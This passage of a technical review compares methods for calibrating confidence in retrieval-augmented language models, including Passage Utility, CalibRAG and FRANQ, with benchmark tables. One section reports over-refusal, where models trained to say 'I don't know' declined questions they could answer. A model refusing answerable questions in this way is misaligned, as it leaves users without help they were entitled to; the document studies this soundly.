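Irrelevant text made calibration worse for all four models, because accuracy fell and confidence didn't fall with it. With irrelevant text, only 39% of Phi-3.5's answers were right, but its mean confidence was about 0.83, calculated from the averages Ozaki and colleagues report for right and wrong answers.

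Supporting text had mixed effects, and the calibration errors it caused were often underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Llama 2 had a mean confidence of about 0.52 when 76% of its answers were right. Such underconfidence would rarely harm users, but it would lead them to check many correct answers. Ozaki and colleagues say that supporting documents improved the calibration of the Phi and Qwen models, but on these questions only Qwen2.5-14B improved. Their description better fits the results on PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 research questions answered yes, no or maybe. There, calibration error fell from 48.2% to 13.7% for Phi-3.5 and from 15.9% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-72B.

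Some models became much less accurate when text was inserted. Even with the supporting explanation, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 59% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This probably reflects a problem with the prompt format more than an effect of retrieval.

### Models that refuse to answer

Real searches usually return a mixture of useful and useless passages, and the useless ones tend to look relevant. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built such mixtures for *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They used a search system to find passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. They then sampled 16 answers and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer.

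| Passages in the prompt | Brier score, LLaMA-3.1-8B (English) | Brier score, Qwen-2.5-7B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Five supporting, five irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 |

A single supporting passage among ten sharply improved the Brier score for both models, mostly because accuracy rose. In a second set of results, which include refusals, one supporting passage raised Qwen's accuracy from 42.7% to 86.3% and lowered its Brier score from 0.245 to 0.079. Giving every answer a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have lowered the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.118, about three quarters of the improvement. The rest suggests that the confidence scores also became more informative, since without passages they did no better than the constant.

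The first set of results leaves out refusals, which matter a lot when every passage is irrelevant. In that case, Qwen refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer reliably without passages, but it refused none of them when the prompt contained only the question. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal. An irrelevant passage can therefore make the system decline a question it could have answered, or make it confident in a wrong answer.

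They then trained Qwen further using several methods. The best-known, R-tuning, finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". The other methods added passages to the training prompts. When the passages were irrelevant, the target was the correct answer if the model could already give it and a refusal if it couldn't. The target was always the correct answer when the passages supported it. In the table, accuracy counts both correct answers and appropriate refusals.

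| Training | Over-refusal, irrelevant passages | Accuracy, irrelevant passages | Brier, irrelevant passages | Accuracy, one supporting | Brier, one supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 | 86.3% | 0.079 |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 | 83.0% | 0.127 |
| With irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 | 78.7% | 0.164 |
| With supporting passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 | 82.7% | 0.068 |

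R-tuning raised accuracy on irrelevant passages because many of its refusals were appropriate, but it also nearly doubled over-refusal and worsened calibration, as measured by the Brier score. The version trained on supporting passages never refused but had the best Brier score in the table for both kinds of prompt. None of the training methods matched the original model's accuracy when a supporting passage was available, and the versions that had learned to refuse sometimes did so even when the answer was in the prompt.

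Comparing the model's uncertainty with and without passages reduces over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues measure the uncertainty without passages and how much it changes when they are added. They use both to decide whether to trust the model's memory or the passages, and the model refuses only if neither seems reliable. With ten irrelevant passages, this method cut the untrained model's over-refusal to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a single threshold on uncertainty, and raised accuracy from 43.7% to 52.3%. Like the correction by Soudani and colleagues, the method needs answers both with and without retrieval. The test also used only irrelevant passages, where falling back on memory helps most.

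### A recalibration map fitted before retrieval

An operator who adds a search system might want to keep using a recalibration map fitted on questions without documents. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) tested how such a map performs as evidence accumulates. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They answered first without evidence and then after each of three additions of text, which mixed supporting passages with distractors, and stated a confidence each time. Every answer was recorded in advance, so raw and recalibrated confidences could be compared on the same answers.

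The map came from isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Chhikara fitted it on separate questions without evidence and then left it unchanged. The table gives ECE before and after applying the map.

| Model | No evidence | One addition | Two additions | Three additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.2% to 2.5% | 27.4% to 18.1% | 27.3% to 16.7% | 15.4% to 23.0% |
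| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.7% to 2.5% | 12.2% to 9.5% | 12.7% to 8.6% | 6.1% to 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% to 2.0% | 22.0% to 5.5% | 21.0% to 7.0% | 12.8% to 14.6% |

Adding evidence made the raw confidences much better calibrated. Mistral's ECE fell from 44.2% with no evidence to 15.4% after three additions, and the other two models' ECE fell by at least half. The map helped up to the second addition but hurt at the third.

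Made-up numbers can illustrate why the map fails at the third addition. Suppose that before retrieval, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 40% of the time, so the map learns to replace 0.9 with 0.4. If three additions of evidence raise the accuracy of such answers to 80%, the raw confidence is too high by only 0.1. The map still outputs 0.4, which is too low by 0.4, because it corrects for overconfidence that has mostly disappeared.

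These errors matter when software acts on a model's confidence. In a simulation, Chhikara had a program accept an answer if its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieve more evidence, up to three times. For GPT-OSS on HotpotQA, the map raised the share of all questions with an accepted, correct answer from 70.7% to 78.7%. For Mistral on MuSiQue, it lowered that share from 15.9% to 3.3%, because the program accepted only 7.3% of answers. Always using all three additions and accepting whatever Mistral answered would have given 54.9%.

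The obvious fix is to fit a separate map for each stage of retrieval, though this requires graded answers from every stage. The experiment also used better evidence than a real search would provide, since it included passages labeled in the datasets as supporting the answer. With a weaker search, accuracy would rise less, and the old map might stay useful for longer.

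## The case for judging confidence from the retrieved passages

Retrieved text often makes a model more certain whether or not it helps, so existing post-hoc scores broke several of the axioms that Soudani and colleagues proposed. Supporters of evidence-conditioned estimates would rather look at the documents themselves. If an answer rests on retrieved passages, its reliability should be predictable from the question $x$ and the passages $R$, even before the model has written anything:

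$$c(x,R) \approx P(y = 1 \mid x, R)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's eventual answer is right. P(IK) already responded to source documents in the prompt, although its training contained none. The two main methods below train on retrieved documents from the start.

A confidence score that is ready before the answer lets a system search again, pick a better passage or decline to answer. It can also take little compute, because a small scorer can read the passages one at a time, whereas semantic entropy requires a large model to generate ten more answers from a long prompt.

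The disadvantage, shared with P(IK), is that every answer written from the same passages gets the same score. Suppose a model given certain passages answers "Seti I" (the correct answer) 70% of the time and "Ramesses II" the other 30%. The best estimate before it answers is 0.7, whichever name it then writes. An estimator that also takes the answer as input could in principle give "Seti I" a score near 1 and "Ramesses II" a score near 0.

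### Relevance, sufficiency and usefulness

The scores that search engines already give passages for how well they match the question are weak predictors of answer quality. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five measures of retrieval quality with three search systems on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. With two passages in the prompt, the rank correlation between a single measure and answer quality ranged from −0.13 to 0.30. Combining several kinds of features, including how probable the passages' text is under the model, gave better predictions.

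A relevant passage can lead a model to a wrong answer. In one example, a model asked who won the most MVP awards in the NBA correctly names Kareem Abdul-Jabbar from memory. It gets the question wrong after reading a passage about a player who won the award "a record six times", because the passage leaves out his name.

A stricter test is whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge this from the question and passages alone, and it was right on 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. But the strongest models in the study, which are now old, still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. They got some of these questions wrong without any passages, so partial evidence must sometimes be enough. A system that accepted answers only when the passages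 were sufficient would therefore reject many correct ones. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence, which raised by 2–10% the share of given answers that were correct.

Some systems check the passages before the model answers and the answer afterwards. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) first filters passages with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a cut-off that a chosen share of the correct passages should pass. A classifier then uses the model's attention weights to estimate whether the answer is consistent with the passages. The filter improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. Its statistical guarantee holds only if new questions are interchangeable with the held-out ones, which depends on how the retriever is set up.

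### How Passage Utility works

Whether a passage helps depends on which model reads it. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, therefore train a scorer on one target model's successes and failures. They call the method Passage Utility. The labels come from running the target model on one passage at a time:

1. Retrieve five passages for each training question.
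2. Give the target model the question with a single passage and record its answer.
3. Have a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, mark the answer as right ($a = 1$) or wrong ($a = 0$).
4. Have an entailment model rate from 0 to 1 how well the passage supports the answer, and call this $e$.
5. Set the passage's utility to $(a + e)/2$.

A right answer that the passage strongly supports, with $e = 0.9$, has a utility of 0.95. A right answer from memory that the passage barely supports, with $e = 0.1$, has a utility of 0.55. A wrong answer copied faithfully from a misleading passage has a utility of 0.45. Utility is never below 0.5 for right answers or above 0.5 for wrong ones, so support from the passage only affects the order within each group.

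The scorer is a small network based on BERT, an early language model, with extra layers that turn a question and a passage into one number $v$. Training combines two losses. The first compares pairs of passages for the same question. If passage $i$ is more useful than passage $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (v_i - v_j)\bigr)$$

which is zero once $v_i$ exceeds $v_j$ by a margin $m$. With a margin of 1 and a difference of 0.4, for example, the loss is 0.6. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, is binary cross-entropy on whether the answer was right, with $\sigma(v)$ as the predicted probability. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.25 or 1 depending on the scorer.

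The ranking loss doesn't make scores comparable between questions, because adding 10 to the scores of all five passages for one question would leave every difference $v_i - v_j$ unchanged. A confidence estimate has to be comparable between questions, and the cross-entropy term provides the common scale.

At test time the target model reads all five passages together, and the overall score is the highest of the five:

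$$u(x,R) = \max_{p \in R} v(x,p)$$

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata call $u$ an uncertainty score, but higher values mean more certainty. In one of their examples, Gemma2-9B is asked who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. It correctly answers Linda Davis when it reads a passage about the duet, but gives wrong names when it reads either of two passages about another of Reba McEntire's albums. The scorer gives those two passages −3.94 and −3.91, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of about 0.02.

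Taking the maximum makes sense if one good passage is enough to answer the question. It can fail when an answer needs two passages that are each useless alone. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata say such questions may need a different rule. The maximum also tends to select overestimates. If five passages each have a true probability of 0.3 and the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the five estimates averages 0.42.

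### Passage Utility against P(True)

The main test uses 400 questions from each of six question sets. One of them, RefuNQ, mixes ordinary questions with questions about things that don't exist, such as who does the voice-over in "the Requirtion". The strongest competitor is a version of P(True) that gets extra help from 20 graded examples and ten sampled answers in its prompt. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

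| Questions | Gemma2-9B: P(True) / Passage Utility | Llama-3.1-8B: P(True) / Passage Utility | Mistral-7B: P(True) / Passage Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| SQuAD | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| PopQA | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
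| RefuNQ | 0.62 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.80 |

With 400 questions, each of these values has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the smallest gaps could easily be noise. The large gaps mostly favour Passage Utility, which takes five passes of a BERT-sized model per question, while P(True) takes generating eleven answers and then running another long prompt.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from RefuNQ, where Gemma's perplexity predicts errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). RefuNQ has no training questions, so the scorer learned from SQuAD alone. A model asked about an invented thing may answer confidently and then judge its own answer to be true, while a scorer can learn that none of the passages fits the question. However, the test counts refusals as wrong answers, so some of the errors the scorer detects may be cases where the model sensibly declined to answer.

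Passage Utility loses most clearly on TriviaQA with Llama, where it scored 0.78, against 0.88 for P(True) and 0.80 for perplexity, which requires no extra computation. Llama may answer many of these questions correctly whatever the passages contain, and a small scorer has little way of predicting which ones. Chance may also have played a part, because Passage Utility and P(True) were much closer on the development questions, at 0.84 and 0.86.

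The gains are in discrimination, which Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata measure with AUROC and accuracy after rejection. They report no ECE or Brier score, so the experiments don't show whether $\sigma(u)$ would work as a probability. Accuracy after rejection gives a sense of the practical value. Gemma2-27B was right 65% of the time when it answered every question and 74% when it answered only the 80% with the highest scores. Gemma2-2B, a far smaller model, reached 68% under the same rule.

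#### Which part of the training matters

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also trained scorers with parts of the loss changed. These are average AUROCs on the development questions:

| Training loss | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correctness and entailment, plus cross-entropy | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Ranking by entailment only, plus cross-entropy | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
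| Cross-entropy only | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

They conclude that the ranking loss helps, but the gain is at most 0.03, and Mistral did slightly better without it. Most of the performance comes from predicting whether the model answers correctly. Ranking by entailment alone lowered AUROC by 0.08 for every model. This is expected, because ranking by entailment rewards a passage that leads the model to a faithful but wrong answer.

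#### One scorer for each model and task

Labels from one model's answers don't necessarily apply to another model, so Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate scorer for each combination of model and dataset. Training took less than twelve hours on one GPU, but collecting the labels took more work. For the largest datasets, they used about half of the roughly 79,000 training questions, with five passages per question, so they had to generate and grade nearly 200,000 answers.

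Reusing a scorer on other questions saves this work but often lowers accuracy. When Gemma's SQuAD scorer was applied to other datasets, AUROC stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on Natural Questions, from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions. P(True) also got worse when its 20 examples came from SQuAD, dropping from 0.75 to 0.63 on TriviaQA, so the need for familiar examples isn't limited to trained scorers.

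Some errors come from judging passages by their wording. One question is about which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in September 1888. None of the three passages shown is about *National Geographic*, the correct answer, but they share many words with the question and get high scores. Gemma answers "The Yellow Book" and repeats it in the sampled answers, so checking whether the samples agree would have missed this error too.

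### What decision calibration means

Passage Utility predicts whether the model's answer is right. People often use a model differently, reading what it writes and then making up their own minds. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define calibration in terms of this reader. A reader sees a text $z$, later faces a question $x$, and gives a probability to each possible answer, which one can write as $f(x,z)$. The text-writing model is calibrated for that reader if the reader's own probabilities are. In the simplest version, whenever the reader's favourite answer has a probability of $\beta$, it should be right a share $\beta$ of the time:

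$$P\Bigl(y = \arg\max_j f(x,z)_j \;\Big|\; \max_j f(x,z)_j = \beta\Bigr) = \beta$$

Here $y$ is the true answer rather than a mark of right or wrong.

The motivating example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a model and then chooses a treatment. Suppose treating the wrong condition carries a loss of 10 and ordering another test carries a loss of 2. If the doctor's 90% confidence is calibrated, treating immediately has an expected loss of 1, so the test isn't worth ordering. If the doctor's diagnoses at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, treating immediately has an expected loss of 4, and the doctor should have ordered the test.

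Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". They first trained it on summaries of many sampled texts, in which the stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim appeared in those texts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that helped a reader give high probability to the right answer. In both human and automated evaluations, the model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

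Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to retrieved documents in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They object that the earlier method requires fine-tuning three language models, doesn't directly apply to answers based on documents, and relies on PPO, which can be unstable. Their method, CalibRAG, adds one trained function that predicts whether a reader will reach the right decision.

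Jang and colleagues used reliability diagrams to show why retrieval calls for judging confidence from the retrieved passages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence as a number and tested it on Natural Questions. A reliability diagram groups answers by confidence and shows each group's accuracy as a bar. A calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal, and bars below it indicate overconfidence. Adding a retrieved document raised accuracy but raised confidence more, so expected calibration error (ECE) also rose.

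Chhikara found the opposite, that ECE fell as models received more evidence. But that evidence included passages known to support the answer, whereas Jang and colleagues used ordinary search results, in which the top document is often not the best. In their validation data, accuracy was 11% higher when the nine highest-ranked documents were available than when only the first was.

### How CalibRAG learns from simulated decisions

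Collecting thousands of human decisions would be expensive, so Jang and colleagues simulate the reader with a language model. For a question such as "Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?", the simulated reader first writes an open-ended query $q$, perhaps requesting a paragraph about how tomatoes are classified. A search system retrieves 20 documents. For each document $d$, a model writes guidance, which the simulated reader uses to answer the original question ten times. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grades the answers.

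If seven of the ten decisions are right, the training example gets a soft label of $b = 0.7$ in place of a yes or a no. For a predicted confidence $c$, the log loss on this example is $-[0.7\ln c + 0.3\ln(1-c)]$. As with P(IK), it is lowest when the prediction equals the share of samples that are right, because the derivative is zero when

$$\frac{0.7}{c} = \frac{0.3}{1-c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = 0.7$$

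A label from only ten samples is noisy, but the noise tends to cancel out over many similar examples.

The function that makes the prediction is an uncertainty head with documents as an input. The language model is frozen except for LoRA adapters of rank 8. It reads the query and one document, and a linear head takes the last token's hidden state $h$ from the second-to-last layer:

$$f(t,q,d) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot (h(q,d) + W\,\text{PE}(t)) + b_0\bigr)$$

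The input $t$ is the temperature used to sample the simulated reader's decisions, from 1 to 2 during training. $\text{PE}(t)$ expresses it as twelve sine and cosine values, and the learned matrix $W$ maps these to a vector of the same length as $h$. Jang and colleagues interpret a low temperature as a cautious or hurried reader and a high one as a reader willing to explore. The analogy is loose, since a high temperature just makes a language model's choices more random.

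### The four inference stages

On a new question, CalibRAG works as follows:

1. **Retrieve.** Search for 20 documents that match the open-ended query.
2. **Score and select.** Compute $f(t,q,d)$ for each document and pick the highest. If this is at least 0.5, skip to the last stage.
3. **Reformulate, if needed.** Rewrite the query to stress its important terms, retrieve another 20 documents and score them. This stage is optional.
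4. **Decide.** Write guidance from the selected document and show it to the reader together with the confidence.

One test question asks what kind of bug has the American sweetgum as its host plant. The search system's first document mentions the tree in an article about cockroaches, and the simulated reader uses it to name the southern wood cockroach. CalibRAG instead selects a document that describes gypsy moth caterpillars feeding on the tree. CalibRAG gives a confidence of 81%, and the reader answers correctly.

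The system scores each document before the model writes any guidance, so it can compare 20 documents without writing 20 paragraphs. It still runs an 8-billion-parameter model over each document, which takes much more computation than Passage Utility's small scorer.

### CalibRAG's results

The main comparison is with four trained baselines, which all use only the search system's first document. Two are versions of calibration-tuning, and the other two are trained to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 10 or as a word. The table averages results over two question sets, Natural Questions and WebQA, and two search systems. Accuracy is the share of the simulated reader's decisions that are right. The last column gives the Brier score each system would get by always reporting its own overall accuracy.

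| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-tuning, probe | 37.4% | 0.615 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.234 |
| Calibration-tuning, LoRA | 38.4% | 0.719 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.236 |
| Stated confidence, word | 40.3% | 0.567 | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.241 |
| Stated confidence, number | 35.5% | 0.704 | 0.186 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| CalibRAG | 44.3% | 0.762 | 0.061 | 0.203 | 0.247 |
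| CalibRAG, predicting a histogram | 47.1% | 0.747 | 0.158 | 0.229 | 0.249 |

CalibRAG is clearly the best calibrated, and it is the only method whose Brier score is much better than that of a constant prediction. The histogram version, which predicts the distribution of the number of correct decisions out of ten, is more accurate but less well calibrated. The baseline that uses words may do worse because its scale places "Possible" above "Likely".

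The comparison isn't even, because CalibRAG chooses among 20 documents and the baselines get one. Jang and colleagues separate the two effects for WebQA questions with keyword search:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, first document | 36.0% | 0.694 | 0.193 | 0.229 |
| Stated number, best of 20 documents | 42.4% | 0.751 | 0.208 | 0.240 |
| CalibRAG, first document | 42.0% | 0.757 | 0.078 | 0.198 |
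| CalibRAG, best of 20 documents | 43.8% | 0.773 | 0.057 | 0.198 |

When both methods can choose a document, the difference in discrimination nearly disappears. With the other search system, the stated number has a slightly higher AUROC than CalibRAG (0.768 against 0.762), but its ECE is 0.209 against CalibRAG's 0.100. A recalibration map fitted on graded decisions might therefore remove most of CalibRAG's lead, but Jang and colleagues did not test one. CalibRAG would still need much less computation, because using the stated number to choose a document means first generating guidance for all 20.

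With only the first document, CalibRAG is 6 points more accurate than the stated-number baseline, so a better choice of document can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning may have made the baseline write worse guidance, or the displayed confidence may have changed the simulated reader's decisions.

#### Rerankers, Self-RAG and medical questions

Rerankers are models that reorder search results by relevance. Jang and colleagues compared CalibRAG with two of them on HotpotQA, treating relevance scores as confidences:

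| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, which reads question and document together | 35.0% | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo as reranker | 38.5% | 0.606 | 0.248 | 0.297 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.725 | 0.106 | 0.206 |

Relevance scores aren't meant as probabilities, so their poor ECE is unsurprising. The gap in AUROC is better evidence that predicting decisions is more useful than predicting relevance. The result of a further test with a fine-tuned cross-encoder is unusable because its reported Brier score of 2.555 is above the maximum possible score of 1.

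Self-RAG, a model trained to judge its own documents and answers, ranked decisions about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.484 on Natural Questions and 0.519 on WebQA. CalibRAG reached 0.635 and 0.688 with the same older model, Llama 2 7B, and lowered ECE from 0.522 to 0.258 on Natural Questions and from 0.478 to 0.217 on WebQA. CalibRAG's Brier scores of 0.287 and 0.262 were still worse than the 0.25 that results from always giving a confidence of 0.5.

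The medical tests used a new search system, and none of the training questions were medical. Among the baselines, the LoRA version of calibration-tuning has the best AUROC on all three datasets, while the best baseline on the other measures varies.

| Questions | Accuracy: best baseline / CalibRAG | AUROC: best baseline / CalibRAG | ECE: best baseline / CalibRAG | Brier: best baseline / CalibRAG |
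|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, yes/no | 58.0% / 70.8% | 0.652 / 0.667 | 0.319 / 0.241 | 0.346 / 0.261 |
| MMLU, medical | 55.4% / 57.2% | 0.669 / 0.689 | 0.326 / 0.063 | 0.354 / 0.223 |
| PubMedQA | 47.1% / 62.2% | 0.567 / 0.666 | 0.387 / 0.225 | 0.395 / 0.269 |

CalibRAG leads in every comparison, but two of its three ECEs are above 0.2, so a doctor could not rely on its confidence scores as stated. Its good ECE on MMLU also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.065 over three runs.

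#### Other ablations

Without the temperature input, the head was overconfident about readers that sample at high temperatures, and including it lowered expected calibration error (ECE). Operators usually don't know which temperature represents a particular reader, so the main tests average the head's predictions over six temperatures from 1.0 to 1.5.

Reformulating the query improved results on both general question sets with both search systems. On BioASQ, raising the threshold for a second search from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 35.0% to 36.5% and AUROC from 0.712 to 0.772, but calibration worsened slightly, with ECE rising from 0.250 to 0.271. Jang and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence, since the second search improved decisions more than it raised confidence scores. Accuracy increased with the number of documents to choose from, but there was little gain beyond 40.

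### Answer correctness and decision correctness

The two methods predict different events. Passage Utility estimates whether the model's answer matches the reference, while CalibRAG estimates whether someone who reads the model's guidance ends up with the right answer. If the guidance is right with probability $g$, the reader accepts right guidance with probability $s$ and corrects wrong guidance with probability $r$, then

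$$P(\text{right decision}) = g\,s + (1-g)\,r$$

If guidance is right 60% of the time, a novice who believes everything ($s = 1$, $r = 0$) makes the right decision 60% of the time. An expert with $s = 0.95$ and $r = 0.5$ makes the right decision 77% of the time from the same guidance. A confidence of 0.6 describes the guidance correctly for both readers, but it is calibrated only for the novice's decisions and is too low for the expert's.

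Jang and colleagues tested CalibRAG on a simulated reader, which in the main tests was the same Llama-3.1-8B that writes the guidance. They prompted it to rely heavily on the guidance, as people tend to do. The results held when Phi-4 or a distilled DeepSeek model replaced it, so the method isn't tied to one language model. But the researchers tested no human readers, whose knowledge and willingness to trust a machine vary far more. Kapoor and colleagues found that people rely more on answers with higher scores, but that doesn't show that CalibRAG's scores match how often people decide correctly.

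Showing the confidence can also change the outcome it predicts. The simulated reader, asked for the current year in the Jewish calendar, sees a confidence of 21% and declines to answer. Declining is sensible, but a grader that compares decisions with a reference answer would mark it wrong. Suppose guidance with a score of 0.3 is right 30% of the time and readers decline whenever they see a score that low. None of their decisions at 0.3 would count as right, so a score calibrated for the guidance would be overconfident for the decisions. Jang and colleagues describe collecting the training decisions from the question and guidance alone, but the reader in the tests also sees the score, so the training labels don't include this effect.

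When software acts on an answer without a human reading it, the natural target for calibration is whether the answer is correct. Whether people make correct decisions is closer to what matters for a tool that advises them, but calibrating to that properly would require grading decisions that the tool's users made while seeing its confidence.

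## Checking the answer against sources that may be wrong or disagree

Passage Utility and CalibRAG score each passage without comparing it with the others, so a false passage that reads like a good one can get a high score. The correction by Soudani and colleagues has a similar weakness because it assumes that the retrieved text is true.

Faithfulness and truth can differ in both directions. Suppose someone asks about the Eiffel Tower, and the retrieved passage correctly describes it as the entrance to a world's fair but gives its opening year as 1899 instead of 1889. An answer could then contain four kinds of claim:

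| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports it | The tower was the entrance to a world's fair | The tower opened in 1899 |
| The passage doesn't support it | The tower's frame is wrought iron | The tower's frame is steel |

A check for faithfulness alone would accept the wrong year and reject the wrought iron. The second kind of mistake can be very common. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had small language models write long answers to 76 questions, with three Wikipedia passages for each. In the answers from Llama 3B, 91% of claims were true, but the passages supported only 37%, so more than half of all claims were true and unsupported. This is partly because the prompt told the models to take half their claims from their own knowledge.

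A false passage is harder to detect when no other passage contradicts it. The remaining clues are what the model learned in training and the source's track record. The track record can help calibrate confidence in the source's claims, but it can't show which of them are false.

### Separate estimates for supported and unsupported claims

The method that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, FRANQ, estimates how likely the passages are to support a claim, then combines two estimates of whether the claim is true. If $F$ means that the passages support the claim,

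$$P(\text{true}) = P(F)\,P(\text{true} \mid F) + \bigl(1 - P(F)\bigr)\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{not } F)$$

This equation is always correct, but each term on the right has to be estimated. For long answers, FRANQ uses:

- **Support, $P(F)$:** AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim.
- **Truth if supported:** the product of the claim's token probabilities, with the passages in the prompt.
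- **Truth if unsupported:** the same product after removing the passages from the prompt. This requires one more pass over the existing text but no new text.

For short answers, FRANQ replaces the two products with semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score.

None of these scores is the probability that a claim is true, so Fadeeva and colleagues fit a recalibration map for each using isotonic regression. In their preferred version, they fit one map on supported claims and the other on unsupported claims.

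Some made-up numbers show why the maps matter. Suppose the claim about wrought iron has a support score of 0.2, and its token probabilities multiply to 0.30 with the passages and 0.05 without them. The raw result is

$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

which is far too low for a true claim. If the maps turn 0.30 into 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.85, the result is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.87$$

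These maps can change the ranking of claims, unlike a map applied to the final score, because they adjust the two parts by different amounts and the weights vary from claim to claim.

The table gives results for Llama 3B. PR-AUC is for detecting false claims or answers, and the short-answer columns are averages over four sets of questions.

| Estimate | PR-AUC, long | ECE, long | PR-AUC, short | ECE, short |
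|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim or answer | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.558 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.117 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Degree-matrix score | – | – | 0.629 | 0.14 |
| AlignScore alone | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.13 |
| FRANQ, no maps | 0.100 | 0.44 | 0.553 | 0.64 |
| FRANQ, maps fitted on all claims | 0.103 | 0.02 | 0.628 | 0.07 |
| FRANQ, a map for each condition | 0.140 | 0.03 | 0.631 | 0.07 |

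The low ECE on long answers is much less impressive than it looks, because about 94% of the checkable claims were true and giving every claim a confidence of 0.94 would give an ECE near zero. The maps also learned from graded claims, whereas most of the competing scores were not recalibrated. On short answers, one of those scores, based on the overlap in wording between sampled answers, matched FRANQ's ECE of 0.07 without a map.

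FRANQ's gain in discrimination is also small on short answers, where it beat the degree-matrix score by 0.002. On three other models, it beat the best score that needs no graded answers by 0.007 to 0.029. On long answers, its PR-AUC of 0.140 is more than twice the chance level of about 0.06, but the ranking of methods varied between models. Plain token entropy beat FRANQ on Llama 8B (0.102 against 0.081). On Gemma 4B, the version of FRANQ with maps fitted on all claims beat the preferred version (0.150 against 0.090).

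Such reversals could easily be noise, because each of those two test sets contained fewer than 30 false claims. The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o with web search labeled the claims, and people rechecked those it marked false or unverifiable. After this check, about 9% of the Llama 3B labels were still wrong, which is more than the share of claims that were false.

The evidence is better for treating unsupported claims separately. On those claims alone, the probability had an AUROC of 0.667 when computed without passages and 0.538 with them. Removing irrelevant text plausibly makes the probability a better measure of what the model remembers.

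#### FRANQ with false passages

Now take the false claim that the tower opened in 1899. Suppose its support score is 0.95 and the calibrated estimates are 0.95 if supported and 0.40 if unsupported. FRANQ gives it a confidence of

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.92$$

because the passage made the wrong year highly probable.

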